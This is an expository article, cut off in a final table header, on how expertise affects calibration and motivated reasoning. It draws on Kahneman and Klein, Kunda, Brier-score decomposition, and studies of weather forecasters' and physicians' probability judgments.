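# When expertise reduces bias and when it makes bias worse

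## What calibration, bias and expertise mean, and when expertise is expected to help

People turn to expert judgment when a question calls for knowledge they lack, such as whether a child's fever is dangerous or whether a burning building is about to fall. Psychologists have studied expert judgment since the 1940s, and for decades they were split into two camps. One camp began with chess masters, who see a promising move almost at once, went on to study fire commanders and intensive-care nurses, and was impressed by their judgment. The other followed the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed about 20 comparisons between human forecasters, most of them clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas. The formulas did better in almost every comparison. In 2009 Daniel Kahneman, a prominent sceptic, and Gary Klein, a prominent admirer of expert judgment, published *Conditions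 for Intuitive Expertise* after several years of trying to pin down where they disagreed. They found that they mostly agreed. Experience produces real skill in some kinds of work and mainly overconfidence in others, and they thought one could tell in advance which result to expect.

### Two failures that share the name "bias"

Miscalibration is a mismatch between how sure people are and how often they are right. Its usual form is overconfidence. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that when people are 90% confident in a prediction, they are typically correct about 70% of the time. Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by a wish to reach a particular conclusion, whether or not the reasoner notices the wish. A physician who is 90% sure and right 70% of the time is miscalibrated but may not care which diagnosis is true, whereas a parent working out which child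 started a fight usually cares about the answer.

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) bases its account of motivated reasoning on a distinction between accuracy goals and directional goals. People with an accuracy goal want to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want to reach a particular conclusion. Experimenters create accuracy goals by making mistakes more consequential without making any answer more attractive, for instance by telling people that they will have to justify their judgments to others. People given accuracy goals rely less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In an experiment by Tetlock and Kim that Kunda reviews, they also predicted strangers' answers to a personality test more accurately and with less overconfidence. In related experiments, telling people that they would have to justify a judgment helped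 only if they were told before they saw the evidence.

People with a directional goal, by contrast, try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, so they search their memory for facts and rules that support the answer they want. They do not notice that this search is one-sided, and with a different goal they might have built the opposite case just as sincerely.

Kunda saw no reason to assume that the two kinds of goal work through the same mechanism, and the remedies differ. In another study she reviews, Lord, Lepper and Preston examined people's tendency to judge research more harshly when its results go against their own position. Asking people how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite removed this tendency, while telling them to be objective had no effect. Wanting to be right helps only if a person has a better method available and recognises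 it as better. In one experiment, people who expected to justify their predictions thought harder and as a result gave more weight to irrelevant information.

So a person can want only the truth and still be badly overconfident. A person can also be well calibrated overall and still be biased by what she wants. Suppose a political forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of 100 events, 50 that she hopes for and 50 that she dreads. If 30 of the hoped-for events and 40 of the dreaded ones happen, 70 of the 100 have come true and her record looks perfect. Yet she overestimated the chance of the events she wanted by ten percentage points and underestimated the chance of those she feared by ten. Her calibration record will show this only if someone sorts it by what she wanted. Kunda points out that to detect a directional goal, researchers have to compare people with opposite goals reading the same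 material, or people with the same goal reading material that points in opposite directions.

### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Forecasters are calibrated if about 70% of the events to which they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise for every other probability they use. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on 40% of days, anyone can be calibrated by forecasting a 40% chance of rain every morning. But that forecaster would have no resolution, which measures how well a judge's probabilities separate cases that turn out differently.

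The Brier score, which comes from meteorology, reflects both in a single number. Brier (1950), at the US Weather Bureau, proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, after meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts. In the form now usual for yes-or-no events, it is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry.

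Meteorologists later found that the score splits exactly into three terms:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − resolution

Suppose a forecaster gave the chance of rain on each of 100 days. She said 20% on 50 of them, and it rained on 10 of those. She said 80% on the other 50, and it rained on 30 of those. Overall it rained on 40 days, a base rate of 0.4.

- Uncertainty depends only on the weather. It is the base rate times its complement, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which is also the score of someone who says 40% every day.
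- Miscalibration is the squared gap between what she said and what happened, averaged over the days. On the 20% days the gap is zero. On the 80% days it rained 60% of the time, a gap of 0.2, which squares to 0.04. Half the days have no gap, so the average is 0.02.
- Resolution is the squared distance between the rain frequency in each group and the base rate, again averaged. The frequencies are 0.2 and 0.6, each 0.2 away from 0.4, so the average is 0.04.

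Her score is 0.24 + 0.02 − 0.04 = 0.22. Adding up the 100 squared errors one at a time gives the same figure.

The two parts of the score that depend on the forecaster, calibration and resolution, improve in different ways. Zhu and Ebert, two specialists in checking weather forecasts, note that statistical correction after the fact can always fix miscalibration but cannot improve resolution. In the example, a clerk who knew nothing about weather could see from the record that it rained on only 60% of the days given an 80% chance, and relabel the forecasts. That would lower the score to 0.20. Lowering it further would require knowing enough about the weather to tell which of those 50 days will be wet. An expert can therefore be far better than a novice at separating cases but no better at assigning probabilities to them.

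The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best score they can expect by reporting the probability they actually believe. Say a forecaster believes the chance of rain is p and reports q. With probability p it rains and the penalty is (1−q)²; with probability 1−p it stays dry and the penalty is q². The expected penalty is

p(1−q)² + (1−p)q²

which multiplies out to (q−p)² + p(1−p). Nothing the forecaster reports can change p(1−p). The remaining part is never negative, and it is zero only at q = p. Someone who believes 70% expects to lose 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming certainty.

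Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, the same person would expect a penalty of 0.42 for honestly saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so forecasters would learn to exaggerate.

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters an incentive to report their beliefs honestly, however they formed them. Someone who has talked himself into believing an event is 90% likely expects his best score from reporting 90%. His score can suffer for that belief only once outcomes are known, and some questions never produce outcomes.

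### What counts as expertise

Larrick and Feiler define expertise as knowledge of a particular domain, acquired through experience or training, that leads to superior and reproducible performance in that domain. Because it requires superior performance, the definition excludes astrologers, who may reason fluently and consistently about the stars and be wrong about people. It also excludes people who succeed by luck, since their performance isn't reproducible.

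Researchers in Klein's tradition often cannot measure performance directly, so they rely on colleagues' opinions of who is good. They have also compared experts with their peers, whereas researchers in Kahneman's tradition have compared them with the best available formula. An experienced clinician may well perform better than a beginner but worse than a formula.

### A valid environment and a chance to learn it

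Kahneman and Klein start from the psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as nothing more than recognition. A cue in the situation brings up information stored in memory, and that information provides the answer. For intuition to be reliable, then, the cues must be informative and the person must have had the opportunity to learn them.

In a valid environment, observable cues are reliably related to what happens next. Neonatal intensive care is one example. Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter, who found that nurses could spot infants developing dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how, but careful interviewing identified the cues they used. Some were absent from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The stock market has very low validity,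 because if public information could predict a price rise, buyers would already have pushed the price up. Kahneman and Klein also put long-range political forecasting in this category, citing Philip Tetlock's finding that experts did no better at it than newspaper readers.

An environment can be valid even if its outcomes are uncertain. Poker, for example, counts as valid because good players can learn to pick favourable bets, although chance means they will lose many of them.

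The opportunity to learn means prolonged practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. It can be missing even where the cues are good. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding around its steel. There may well have been signs of what was about to happen to the building, but nobody there had fought such a fire before.

People judge poorly from weak cues partly because they use them inconsistently. Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and fitted an equation to each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians whose judgments they were based on. They used only what the clinicians already knew, but applied it the same way every time. A later review by Grove and colleagues covered 136 comparisons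 of human and mechanical judgment, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. The mechanical method was more accurate in 63, the humans in 8, and 65 showed no difference. Kahneman and Klein take this as evidence about low-validity tasks. They reject the broader conclusion that people are inept, because people with enough practice and fast feedback generally find simple, valid cues where they exist.

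People cannot tell by introspection whether the two conditions hold because, according to Kahneman and Klein, correct and baseless intuitions feel the same. Confidence depends largely on how well the pieces of a story fit together, so weak, repetitive evidence can make people very confident. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were close to worthless, but he remained just as confident about the next candidate. He later called this the illusion of validity. His experience also suggests that even an accurate summary of someone's record may not reduce their confidence in new judgments.

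Klein's experience was more encouraging. The engineers and logistics specialists he had studied tended to refuse questions outside their competence, and he suspected this was partly because they faced personal risk if they made a mistake. But neither author would accept an expert's confidence as evidence. They advise looking at the environment and the person's history of learning it.

### Feedback that misleads

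In a third kind of environment, people learn the wrong lesson from experience, which is worse than having no feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called such environments wicked. His best-known example is a physician whose predictions of typhoid came true because he was spreading the disease with his hands.

Larrick and Feiler call an environment wicked when its feedback is distorted, ambiguous or delayed, and most such environments are ordinary. A manager sees how the people she hires perform but never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. Because she gets this selective feedback, which arrives only for the cases her own decisions picked out, she can't check whether the qualities she hires for predict performance. Shopkeepers also get incomplete feedback. When stock is left over, they know exactly how far they overestimated demand, but when they sell out, they know only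 that they ordered too little. Feiler, Tong and Larrick found that people learning from such records came to underestimate demand, even with plenty of practice, training in supply chain principles and incentives to be accurate.

### Which professions, and which tasks

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that research on experts looked contradictory because decision researchers and cognitive psychologists had studied different kinds of work. Decision researchers had mostly studied fields concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, and cognitive psychologists had mostly studied fields with stable subject matter, such as physics. Kahneman and Klein report that, in his review, experienced people performed well as livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, photo interpreters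 and insurance analysts. They performed poorly as stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.

Shanteau then asked what the tasks on each list had in common. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Competence in experts summary*, gives his characteristics in pairs:

| Goes with good performance | Goes with poor performance |
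|---|---|
| Static stimuli | Changing stimuli |
| Decisions about things | Decisions about behaviour |
| Experts agree on the stimuli | Experts disagree on the stimuli |
| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems |
| Some errors expected | Few errors expected |
| Repetitive tasks | Unique tasks |
| Feedback available | Feedback unavailable |
| Objective analysis available | Subjective analysis only |
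| Problem can be broken into parts | Problem cannot be broken into parts |
| Decision aids common | Decision aids rare |

Readers of the post fairly objected that experts create several of these features. Early steelmaking had most of the features in the right-hand column, and metalworkers moved it to the left-hand column over centuries. Decision aids and agreement among experts may therefore be results of expertise as much as causes of it. Predictability is harder to explain as a result of expertise, though people can discover previously unknown cues.

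Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Kahneman and Klein use the term fractionated expertise for real skill at some of a profession's tasks and little at others, and they think it is the rule. An auditor may be expert on accounts receivable but much weaker on signs of fraud. A financial analyst may judge well how a company will do but be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. Larrick and Feiler find that sports pundits can estimate the margin of a football game but cannot say which team will beat the estimate. Kahneman regarded this uneven skill as one source of overconfidence. The analyst earns confidence on questions with quick feedback and carries it over to long-term questions, where feedback is late or unclear, and neither the analyst nor the client can easily see where the skill stops.

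### The rival prediction

On Kahneman and Klein's account, practice should improve judgment where the cues are valid and the feedback is good, but elsewhere it may add only confidence. That account is mainly about people who are trying to get the answer right. Kunda writes that people who want a particular answer come to believe it "only to the extent that reason permits", because they need a justification that looks respectable. Her work suggests that expertise could make these people more biased. Experts have more facts to draw on and know more objections to unwelcome evidence, so if wishful belief is limited by the ability to justify it, they should be more able to believe what they want. They would be better than novices at rationalization, which is building a justification for a conclusion reached on other grounds.

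Kunda's own evidence does not settle whether careful thought reduces bias or increases it. In a study by Howard-Pitney, Borgida and Omoto, people who cared a great deal about raising the drinking age thought about the arguments more thoroughly than people who cared less, but they were also more one-sided, with a larger share of hostile thoughts about the opposing case. They held more extreme views to begin with, though, so their thoroughness may not be what made them one-sided. In other experiments, when people disliked a proposal that would affect their own lives, strong arguments for it persuaded them more than they persuaded people with nothing at stake. The people affected had thought carefully about the arguments and did not ignore the unwelcome points they found.

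Knowledge might therefore restrain wishful thinking or help people justify it. To find out which, researchers can give the same evidence to people who want opposite answers and see whether their conclusions move closer together or further apart as their skill increases.

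## Weather forecasters, who learn the next day whether they were right

Rain forecasting meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skill unusually well. Pressure, humidity and wind are reliably related to the next day's rain, and forecasters find out within hours or days whether it fell. They also rarely have a reason to hope for a particular outcome.

The US National Weather Service has included probabilities in its public rain forecasts nationwide since 1965. A private company in Hartford, Connecticut, had started doing so ten years earlier. *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) reports that some forecasters and members of the public resisted the idea at first. Officially, a 30% forecast means a 30% chance of at least a hundredth of an inch of precipitation at an average point in the forecast area during the stated period. The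 Weather Service observes the outcome at a single official rain gauge.

Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, and Robert Winkler, who taught in a business school, thought psychologists had relied too heavily on artificial laboratory tasks to study probability judgment. In 1972 and 1973 they ran three experiments with experienced Weather Service forecasters, who made extra forecasts during their ordinary shifts.

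### Rain at one gauge and rain anywhere in the city

Fourteen forecasters in St. Louis took part in the first experiment, from November 1972 to March 1973. Each time they were on duty, they gave the chance of rain at each of five gauges, the average chance across the city, and the chance that rain would fall on at least one of 20 gauges spread over the metropolitan area. They forecast each of the next three twelve-hour periods, producing 771 sets of forecasts.

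Winkler and Murphy (1975), in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, compared these forecasts with the gauge records. The forecasters did very well on the kind of probability they issued every day. Their average forecast for a point in the city was within 0.2 percentage points of the actual frequency of rain, which was 22.7%. Their low probabilities were a little too high and their high probabilities a little too low, so they were, if anything, underconfident.

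The forecasters did much worse on the chance of rain somewhere in the city. On average they put it at 24%, but it rained on at least one gauge in 33% of the periods. On 59 occasions they gave a lower chance of rain somewhere in the city than at one of the five gauges, which can't be right because rain at a gauge is rain in the city. In three-quarters of the sets, a forecaster gave the same number for every question.

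The same forecasters answered both questions about the same clouds on the same night. The most likely difference is practice. Forecasters had years of experience with the official probability and could check it against the official gauge, but they had no regular record of whether it had rained anywhere in the area. Even the researchers had to wait for the data from the 20 gauges. Confusion about definitions probably contributed too. In a survey of almost 700 Weather Service forecasters, only 40% preferred the official definition of a rain probability, and 36% preferred the chance of rain somewhere in the area. But the St. Louis forecasters gave impossible answers even though the correct definitions were printed on their response sheets.

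### Two ways of asking about temperature

Weather Service forecasts gave temperatures without probabilities, so forecasters saw their errors every day but had no practice estimating in advance how large those errors would be. In the second experiment, Murphy and Winkler asked four forecasters in Denver to make such estimates for daily high and low temperatures.

Two of the four forecasters started from probabilities and found ranges to fit them. Each first named a temperature that the real one was equally likely to fall above or below. He then divided the lower and upper halves the same way, and kept dividing until he had one range that should contain the real temperature half the time and a wider one that should contain it three-quarters of the time. The other two started from ranges 5°F and 9°F wide, centred on their best guess, and said how likely the temperature was to fall inside each.

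| Method | Average stated chance | How often the temperature fell inside |
|---|---|---|
| Find a range for a 50% chance | 50% | 45% |
| Find a range for a 75% chance | 75% | 73% |
| Give the chance for a 5°F band | 60% | 46% |
| Give the chance for a 9°F band | 80% | 66% |

The two forecasters who chose their own ranges were close to calibrated over 132 forecasts, while the two who assigned probabilities to fixed bands were overconfident by 14 percentage points over 122 forecasts. With only two people using each method, the gap could be due to the people as much as the method. Murphy and Winkler note that even the overconfident pair did better than the subjects of many earlier experiments, most of whom had answered questions outside their own field, and they attribute this to the forecasters' knowledge of weather. That knowledge seems to have helped, but it was not enough to make the pair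 well calibrated.

### What forecasters did with a computer's advice

By the early 1970s, forecasters could also consult rain probabilities from a system called PEATMOS. It combined a physical model of the atmosphere with statistics on how often rain had followed each kind of model output. If the model predicted 80% humidity, for instance, PEATMOS could use how often it had rained after such predictions.

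The third experiment tested how much this guidance changed forecasters' minds. Nine forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, and six in Seattle studied everything else available to them and wrote down a probability. After seeing the PEATMOS figure, they wrote a final probability. On average they moved about a fifth of the way from their own number towards the computer's, so a forecaster who had said 30% and then saw 80% would typically end up at about 40%. Their final forecasts scored almost the same as their first ones.

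PEATMOS scored slightly better than the forecasters in Great Falls and worse than those in Seattle. The Seattle forecasters were right to be wary of it. *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) reports that the system gave a chance of 80% or more on 210 occasions there, and precipitation followed only a little over half the time. It did not yet take proper account of mountains and other local features. But the forecasters in Great Falls, where the guidance was better, gave it no more weight. They moved 18% of the way towards it, compared with 20% in Seattle. The forecasters may have been reluctant to change their minds because they saw the guidance only after settling on a number.

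The Great Falls figures also show that daily practice did not guarantee calibration, even for rain. These are the final forecasts, made after the forecasters had seen the guidance:

| Stated chance | Number of forecasts | How often precipitation followed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 952 | 2% |
| 20% | 526 | 10% |
| 30% | 271 | 23% |
| 50% | 172 | 49% |
| 60% | 110 | 41% |

Across all 2,646 forecasts, the average stated chance of precipitation was 20%, but precipitation followed about 12% of the time. The forecasts came from a single winter and covered five towns and several overlapping periods, so one dry spell could make many of them too high. But the forecasters had been issuing rain probabilities for years, and their average was much less accurate than the near-perfect averages of their colleagues in St. Louis.

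### Forecasters who saw their own record

None of these experiments changed the feedback that forecasters received. An experiment in Zierikzee, in the south-western Netherlands, came closer. Forecasters there began giving probabilities for wind speed, visibility and precipitation in 1980. In the first year their probabilities were generally too high. The researchers then showed them how their forecasts had compared with the actual weather, and in the second year their forecasts were better calibrated and more skilful. Murphy and the Dutch meteorologist Harald Daan published the comparison in 1984.

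The forecasters received outcome feedback throughout the first year, since they could see each day's weather. In the second year they also received performance feedback, a summary of how often the events they gave each probability had happened. The summary matters because a single day can hardly ever show that a 30% forecast was wrong. If it rains, the forecaster can reasonably say that 30% events do happen. The error appears only when someone collects many such forecasts and finds, for example, that it rained after 15 out of 100.

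Murphy and Daan's *Impacts of Feedback and Experience on the Quality of Subjective Probability Forecasts* cannot, however, separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. Every forecaster got the feedback, so there was no comparison group, and by the second year they all had a year's practice at stating probabilities. Separating the two effects requires laboratory experiments in which some people get a summary of their record and others do not.

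### Thirteen million forecasts

Much larger samples became available once forecasts went online. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, collected almost 13 million rain probabilities from the public websites of the Weather Service and two private companies, The Weather Channel and CustomWeather. The forecasts covered 734 stations across the contiguous United States from November 2008 to October 2010. These are the Weather Service's results for the cooler half of the year:

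| Days ahead | Average forecast | Frequency of precipitation | Mean error | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.1% | 21.8% | −0.017 | 0.469 |
| 2 | 18.8% | 21.9% | −0.031 | 0.409 |
| 3 | 16.8% | 21.8% | −0.050 | 0.329 |

The mean error is the average forecast minus the frequency of precipitation, so a negative figure means the forecasts were too low on average. The skill score is the fraction by which a forecaster's error, measured by the Brier score, is lower than that of someone who forecasts the base rate every day. A skill score of 0.469 means the forecaster's error was about 47% lower.

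Some of the mean error may come from how the website displayed forecasts. The Weather Service did not post chances of 0% and usually omitted 10% too. Bickel and colleagues counted every missing probability as zero, which is how they thought most users would read it. If a forecaster correctly believes there is a 10% chance of rain on 20 days out of 100, and the website shows nothing on those days, counting them as zeros lowers the average forecast by two percentage points. That is more than the one-day error in the table.

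This cannot be the full explanation, because some of the probabilities that the Weather Service did post were also too low. In the warmer half of the year, one-day forecasts between 40% and 80% were about five points too low. Rounding may explain part of this, if forecasters used 40% for everything between 40% and 50%. Most of the Weather Service's probabilities failed a strict statistical test of calibration, but with around a quarter of a million forecasts at each lead time in each season, such a test will detect quite small errors.

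Miscalibration had little effect on the scores. When the Brier score was split into calibration and resolution, resolution contributed about ten times as much. Skill fell between forecasts made one day ahead and those made three days ahead, mainly because resolution fell, while calibration barely changed. Calibration requires a sense of how much one knows, and Weather Service forecasters largely had it. They knew less about the weather three days away and gave fewer extreme probabilities for it.

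### A policy against saying 50%

The Weather Channel could check its forecasts as quickly as the Weather Service could, but it almost never gave a 50% chance of rain for days far ahead. In an earlier study of 42 US locations, *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) counted 16,815 company forecasts for eight days ahead. Of these, 4,082 gave a 60% chance and only 95 gave a 50% chance.

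The company deliberately avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain because it believed viewers would take the figure as an admission that the forecasters had no idea whether it would rain. But it rained on only about 22% of days, so viewers would have learned from a 50% forecast that rain was more than twice as likely as usual. A forecaster who believes the chance is 50% but has to publish 40% or 60% will be miscalibrated however good his judgment is. Feedback can't correct this error, because nobody has made a mistake about the weather. The company's interest in looking knowledgeable affected the numbers the public saw, but not necessarily what any forecaster believed.

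The long-range forecasts had another problem besides the company's policy of avoiding forecasts of 50%. When Bickel and Kim grouped the nine-day forecasts by stated probability, it rained between 12% and 32% of the time in every group, so a forecast of 60% that far ahead was much too high. These forecasts came from computers, and human forecasters rarely edited them.

When people did step in, their software seems to have introduced a different error. When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for later the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. The company's meteorologists could adjust the probability only indirectly, by changing a verbal forecast from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", for example. A program then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new words. The program counted any chance up to 29% as dry weather. Bickel and Kim suspect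 that it barely distinguished between low probabilities, so a meteorologist who knew that the chance was nearer 5% than 25% had no good way to put that into the forecast.

### What people add to the machine

Weather Channel meteorologists routinely edited forecasts for up to six days ahead but rarely changed those for later days. In the cooler months of the 2008–2010 data, the company's skill score fell from 0.117 at six days to 0.056 at seven. At eight days it was below zero, so viewers would have done better to assume the base rate. Bickel and colleagues conclude that the human forecasters added considerable skill.

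Their own data give a reason for doubt. CustomWeather's skill score fell even more steeply, from 0.154 at six days to −0.099 at seven. Its founder told them that beyond that point the company had only coarse data without proper rain probabilities, so it had to derive them from predicted rainfall totals. The Weather Channel's long-range forecasts may have been poor because their inputs were poor, and the lack of human editors may have mattered less than it seems.

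Murphy and Winkler's third experiment was a fairer comparison because people and machine forecast the same weather, and each did better in one city. We can't infer much from either result about what a forecaster can add today, because the computer models have improved enormously since. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put a machine-learning model into routine operation alongside its physical one.

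### Why forecasters are good at rain

Quick feedback is the usual explanation for forecasters' calibration, but their job has other advantages, including computer guidance. Forecasters in Great Falls and Seattle had mostly settled on their final number before they saw the computer's. If forecasters in St. Louis did the same, simply copying the computer cannot explain their results. By 2008 the guidance was much better, and the published Weather Service forecasts do not show how much of their calibration came from the forecasters rather than the computer.

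Another advantage is that forecasters want to be accurate and seldom care whether it rains. Their record is therefore evidence about overconfidence, but it provides very little evidence about motivated reasoning. It doesn't show whether the same feedback would have worked on people who badly wanted a dry day.

Forecasters do worse on hail than on rain. Hail is rarer and often falls on a strip of land so narrow that no one is there to report it, which leaves forecasters with fewer cases to learn from and less reliable feedback on each.

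Working with probabilities every day does not seem to make forecasters better judges of their own knowledge in general. The psychologist Gideon Keren reported in 1985 that weather forecasters were no better calibrated than students on general-knowledge questions. This fits what happened in St. Louis, where forecasters' skill at predicting rain at one gauge did not even carry over to predicting rain somewhere in the same city.

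## Physicians who are calibrated on one diagnosis and not on another

Like a rain forecaster, a pediatrician who sends a coughing child for a chest x-ray can estimate how likely it is to show pneumonia and soon find out whether it does. Berwick and Thibodeau (1983) collected such estimates from 56 pediatricians at different stages of training, for 392 chest x-rays and 595 throat cultures. A throat culture tests whether a sore throat is a streptococcal infection, or strep, by growing bacteria from a swab. About 29% of the x-rays and 33% of the cultures were positive.

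When predicting x-ray results, doctors with more training gave better calibrated probabilities and were better at separating the children whose films would show pneumonia from those whose films would be clear. They improved most at recognising the children who did have pneumonia. For throat cultures, Berwick and Thibodeau found no regular improvement with training, either in calibration or in separating positive cultures from negative ones.

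### Coughs and sore throats

Better feedback on x-rays would explain the difference, but Berwick and Thibodeau do not mention any difference in feedback when they summarise their results. Doctors can also get quick answers from throat cultures. *A five year experience with throat cultures* (1984) describes another clinic, where doctors had to commit to a specific diagnosis even in unclear cases. The clinic called every untreated patient whose culture was positive the following day and started them on an antibiotic, so a missed infection came to light almost at once. Berwick and Thibodeau's pediatricians may still have learned more from x-rays, because a doctor can sometimes look at the film and listen to the chest again while the child is in the building, but this is only a guess.

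Kahneman and Klein's other condition for learning is valid cues, and sore throats do seem to offer some. The *Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* includes a 1986 study by Cebul and Poses of 310 adults, 15 of whom had strep. Going by their own judgment, doctors would have treated 8 of the 15. With a scoring rule called the Centor model and a rule about when to treat, they would have treated all 15, and about as many uninfected patients as they would have on their own judgment. Fifteen cases are too few to measure the gap precisely, but the doctors apparently had information they did not use well.

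Pneumonia is not obviously easier to predict. *Can history and exam alone reliably predict pneumonia?* tested several prediction models on its own patients, and the only one that distinguished patients with pneumonia from those without it to a statistically significant degree included a blood test. These studies covered different patients from Berwick and Thibodeau's, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no reason to think that the pediatricians learned to predict x-ray results because coughs offer better cues.

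More recent studies also find doctors doing worse on sore throats. In *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* (2020), general practitioners in an online study chose between treating symptoms, investigating further and starting treatment. Their choices followed the true probability of disease more closely for appendicitis than for sore throats. On sore throats, agreement with the true risk was 0.76 for doctors under 50 and 0.57 for older ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Younger doctors may have learned scoring rules that older ones never studied. American doctors also did better than Swiss ones, at 0.76 against 0.61, which suggests that local teaching or guidelines matter.

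A simulation from October 2025, *Nursing Performance Using Clinical Prediction Rules for Acute Respiratory Infection Management*, measured how much clinicians agreed. On a similar scale, physicians' agreement about risk was 1.00 for cough cases but 0.04 for sore throats. The sore-throat estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from −0.41 to 0.49. Physicians also ordered too few tests for medium-risk sore throats and prescribed too much for low-risk ones. Nurses working with prediction rules agreed almost perfectly on sore throats but only moderately on coughs. Agreement is not the same as calibration, since doctors can all make the same mistake, but when they disagree about the same patient's risk, at least some of them must be wrong.

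### Learning only from the patients one tests

In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, first published in 1981, Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead (2009) reported that physicians overestimated the probability of pneumonia in real outpatients. But the physicians were sensitive to how much more some symptoms mattered than others, whether a symptom was present or absent, and they appeared to use the base rate correctly. A clerk with good records could therefore fix some of their error, as in the rain example.

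Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski (1981), in *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic*, found that physicians relied on chest x-rays to diagnose pneumonia but did not order them for all the patients who had it. As a result, the physicians got feedback only on patients they already suspected of having pneumonia.

This can mislead a careful doctor. Suppose 1,000 patients come in with a cough and 40 of them have pneumonia. Of those 40, half have crackling sounds in their lungs and three-quarters have a fast pulse. The doctor trusts crackles as a sign of pneumonia, so she x-rays the 100 patients who have them and finds 20 cases.

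All 20 of those patients had crackles, because she x-rayed only patients who did. If crackles and a fast pulse occur independently among patients with pneumonia, 15 of the 20 had a fast pulse. From her own cases, she would conclude that 100% of pneumonia patients have crackles and 75% have a fast pulse, when the true figure for crackles is 50%. The other 20 patients with pneumonia go home with a different diagnosis. Most may recover, and any who get worse may see another doctor. Next winter she will be more confident in ordering x-rays for crackles.

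Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski found that physicians in their clinic preferred the signs associated with pneumonia among patients for whom they had ordered x-rays. Those signs predicted pneumonia less accurately than the signs associated with it across all cases. The researchers concluded that incomplete feedback may lead physicians to keep ordering x-rays inefficiently.

Their data cannot show that the feedback created those habits. If physicians choose patients for x-rays by looking for certain signs, those signs will be common among the cases they confirm, even if the physicians learned to look for them in medical school. Either way, the feedback could not correct the habit, and ordering more x-rays in the same way would not help. To correct it, the doctor in the example would need to x-ray some of the patients she would normally send home.

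Selective feedback could also explain why physicians overestimate pneumonia. In the example, 20% of the patients the doctor x-rays have it, compared with 4% of everyone with a cough, so if she judged by her x-rays, she would think the disease five times as common as it is. But this explanation does not fit a finding in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* (Christensen-Szalanski, Diehr and colleagues, 1982) that experienced clinicians and physician assistants accurately judged the relative frequency of three cough-related diagnoses among outpatients. People can apparently know roughly how common a disease is and still overestimate its probability in a particular patient.

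Selective feedback can also make a disease look rarer than it is. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* simulated cases in which doctors recognise severe forms of a disease more readily than mild ones. The mild cases they miss never enter the records, so researchers who rely on diagnosed patients underestimate how common the disease is and how much its symptoms vary. Doctors who learn from that research then look for the severe form and miss more of the mild cases.

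### Predictions that come true because of the doctor

The physician who spread typhoid had a different problem, because he could see how all his predictions turned out. Early in the twentieth century, he often suspected that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, then went on to the next patient without washing his hands. Many of the patients he had singled out did fall ill. Kahneman and Klein note that Hogarth borrowed the story from the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas.

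If he had written down probabilities, his calibration and Brier score might have looked excellent. A summary of his past performance, like the one the Dutch weather forecasters received, would only have made him more confident. He could have discovered the mistake by comparing patients whose tongues he had felt with similar patients he had left alone, but he had no reason to do so while his predictions kept coming true. Rain forecasters don't have this problem because their forecasts don't affect the weather.

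People who act one way can't see what would have happened if they had acted differently. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, gives a harmless everyday example. You smile at an acquaintance, she smiles back, and you conclude that she likes you. If you hadn't smiled, she might not have either, and you would have concluded that she liked you less.

Doctors face the same difficulty whenever they treat a patient. Suppose a doctor mistakes a viral chest infection for bacterial pneumonia and prescribes an antibiotic. The patient gets better, as he would have anyway, and the doctor remembers a case of pneumonia that she diagnosed and cured.

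### 553 practitioners and four common tests

*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 553 primary care practitioners in the United States between June 2018 and November 2019. The respondents included 290 residents (doctors still in specialist training) and 202 attending physicians (doctors who have finished it). The rest were nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read short descriptions of patients and estimated the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. An expert panel then used published research to set ranges for the correct answers.

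| Diagnosis and stage | Evidence | Median resident | Median attending |
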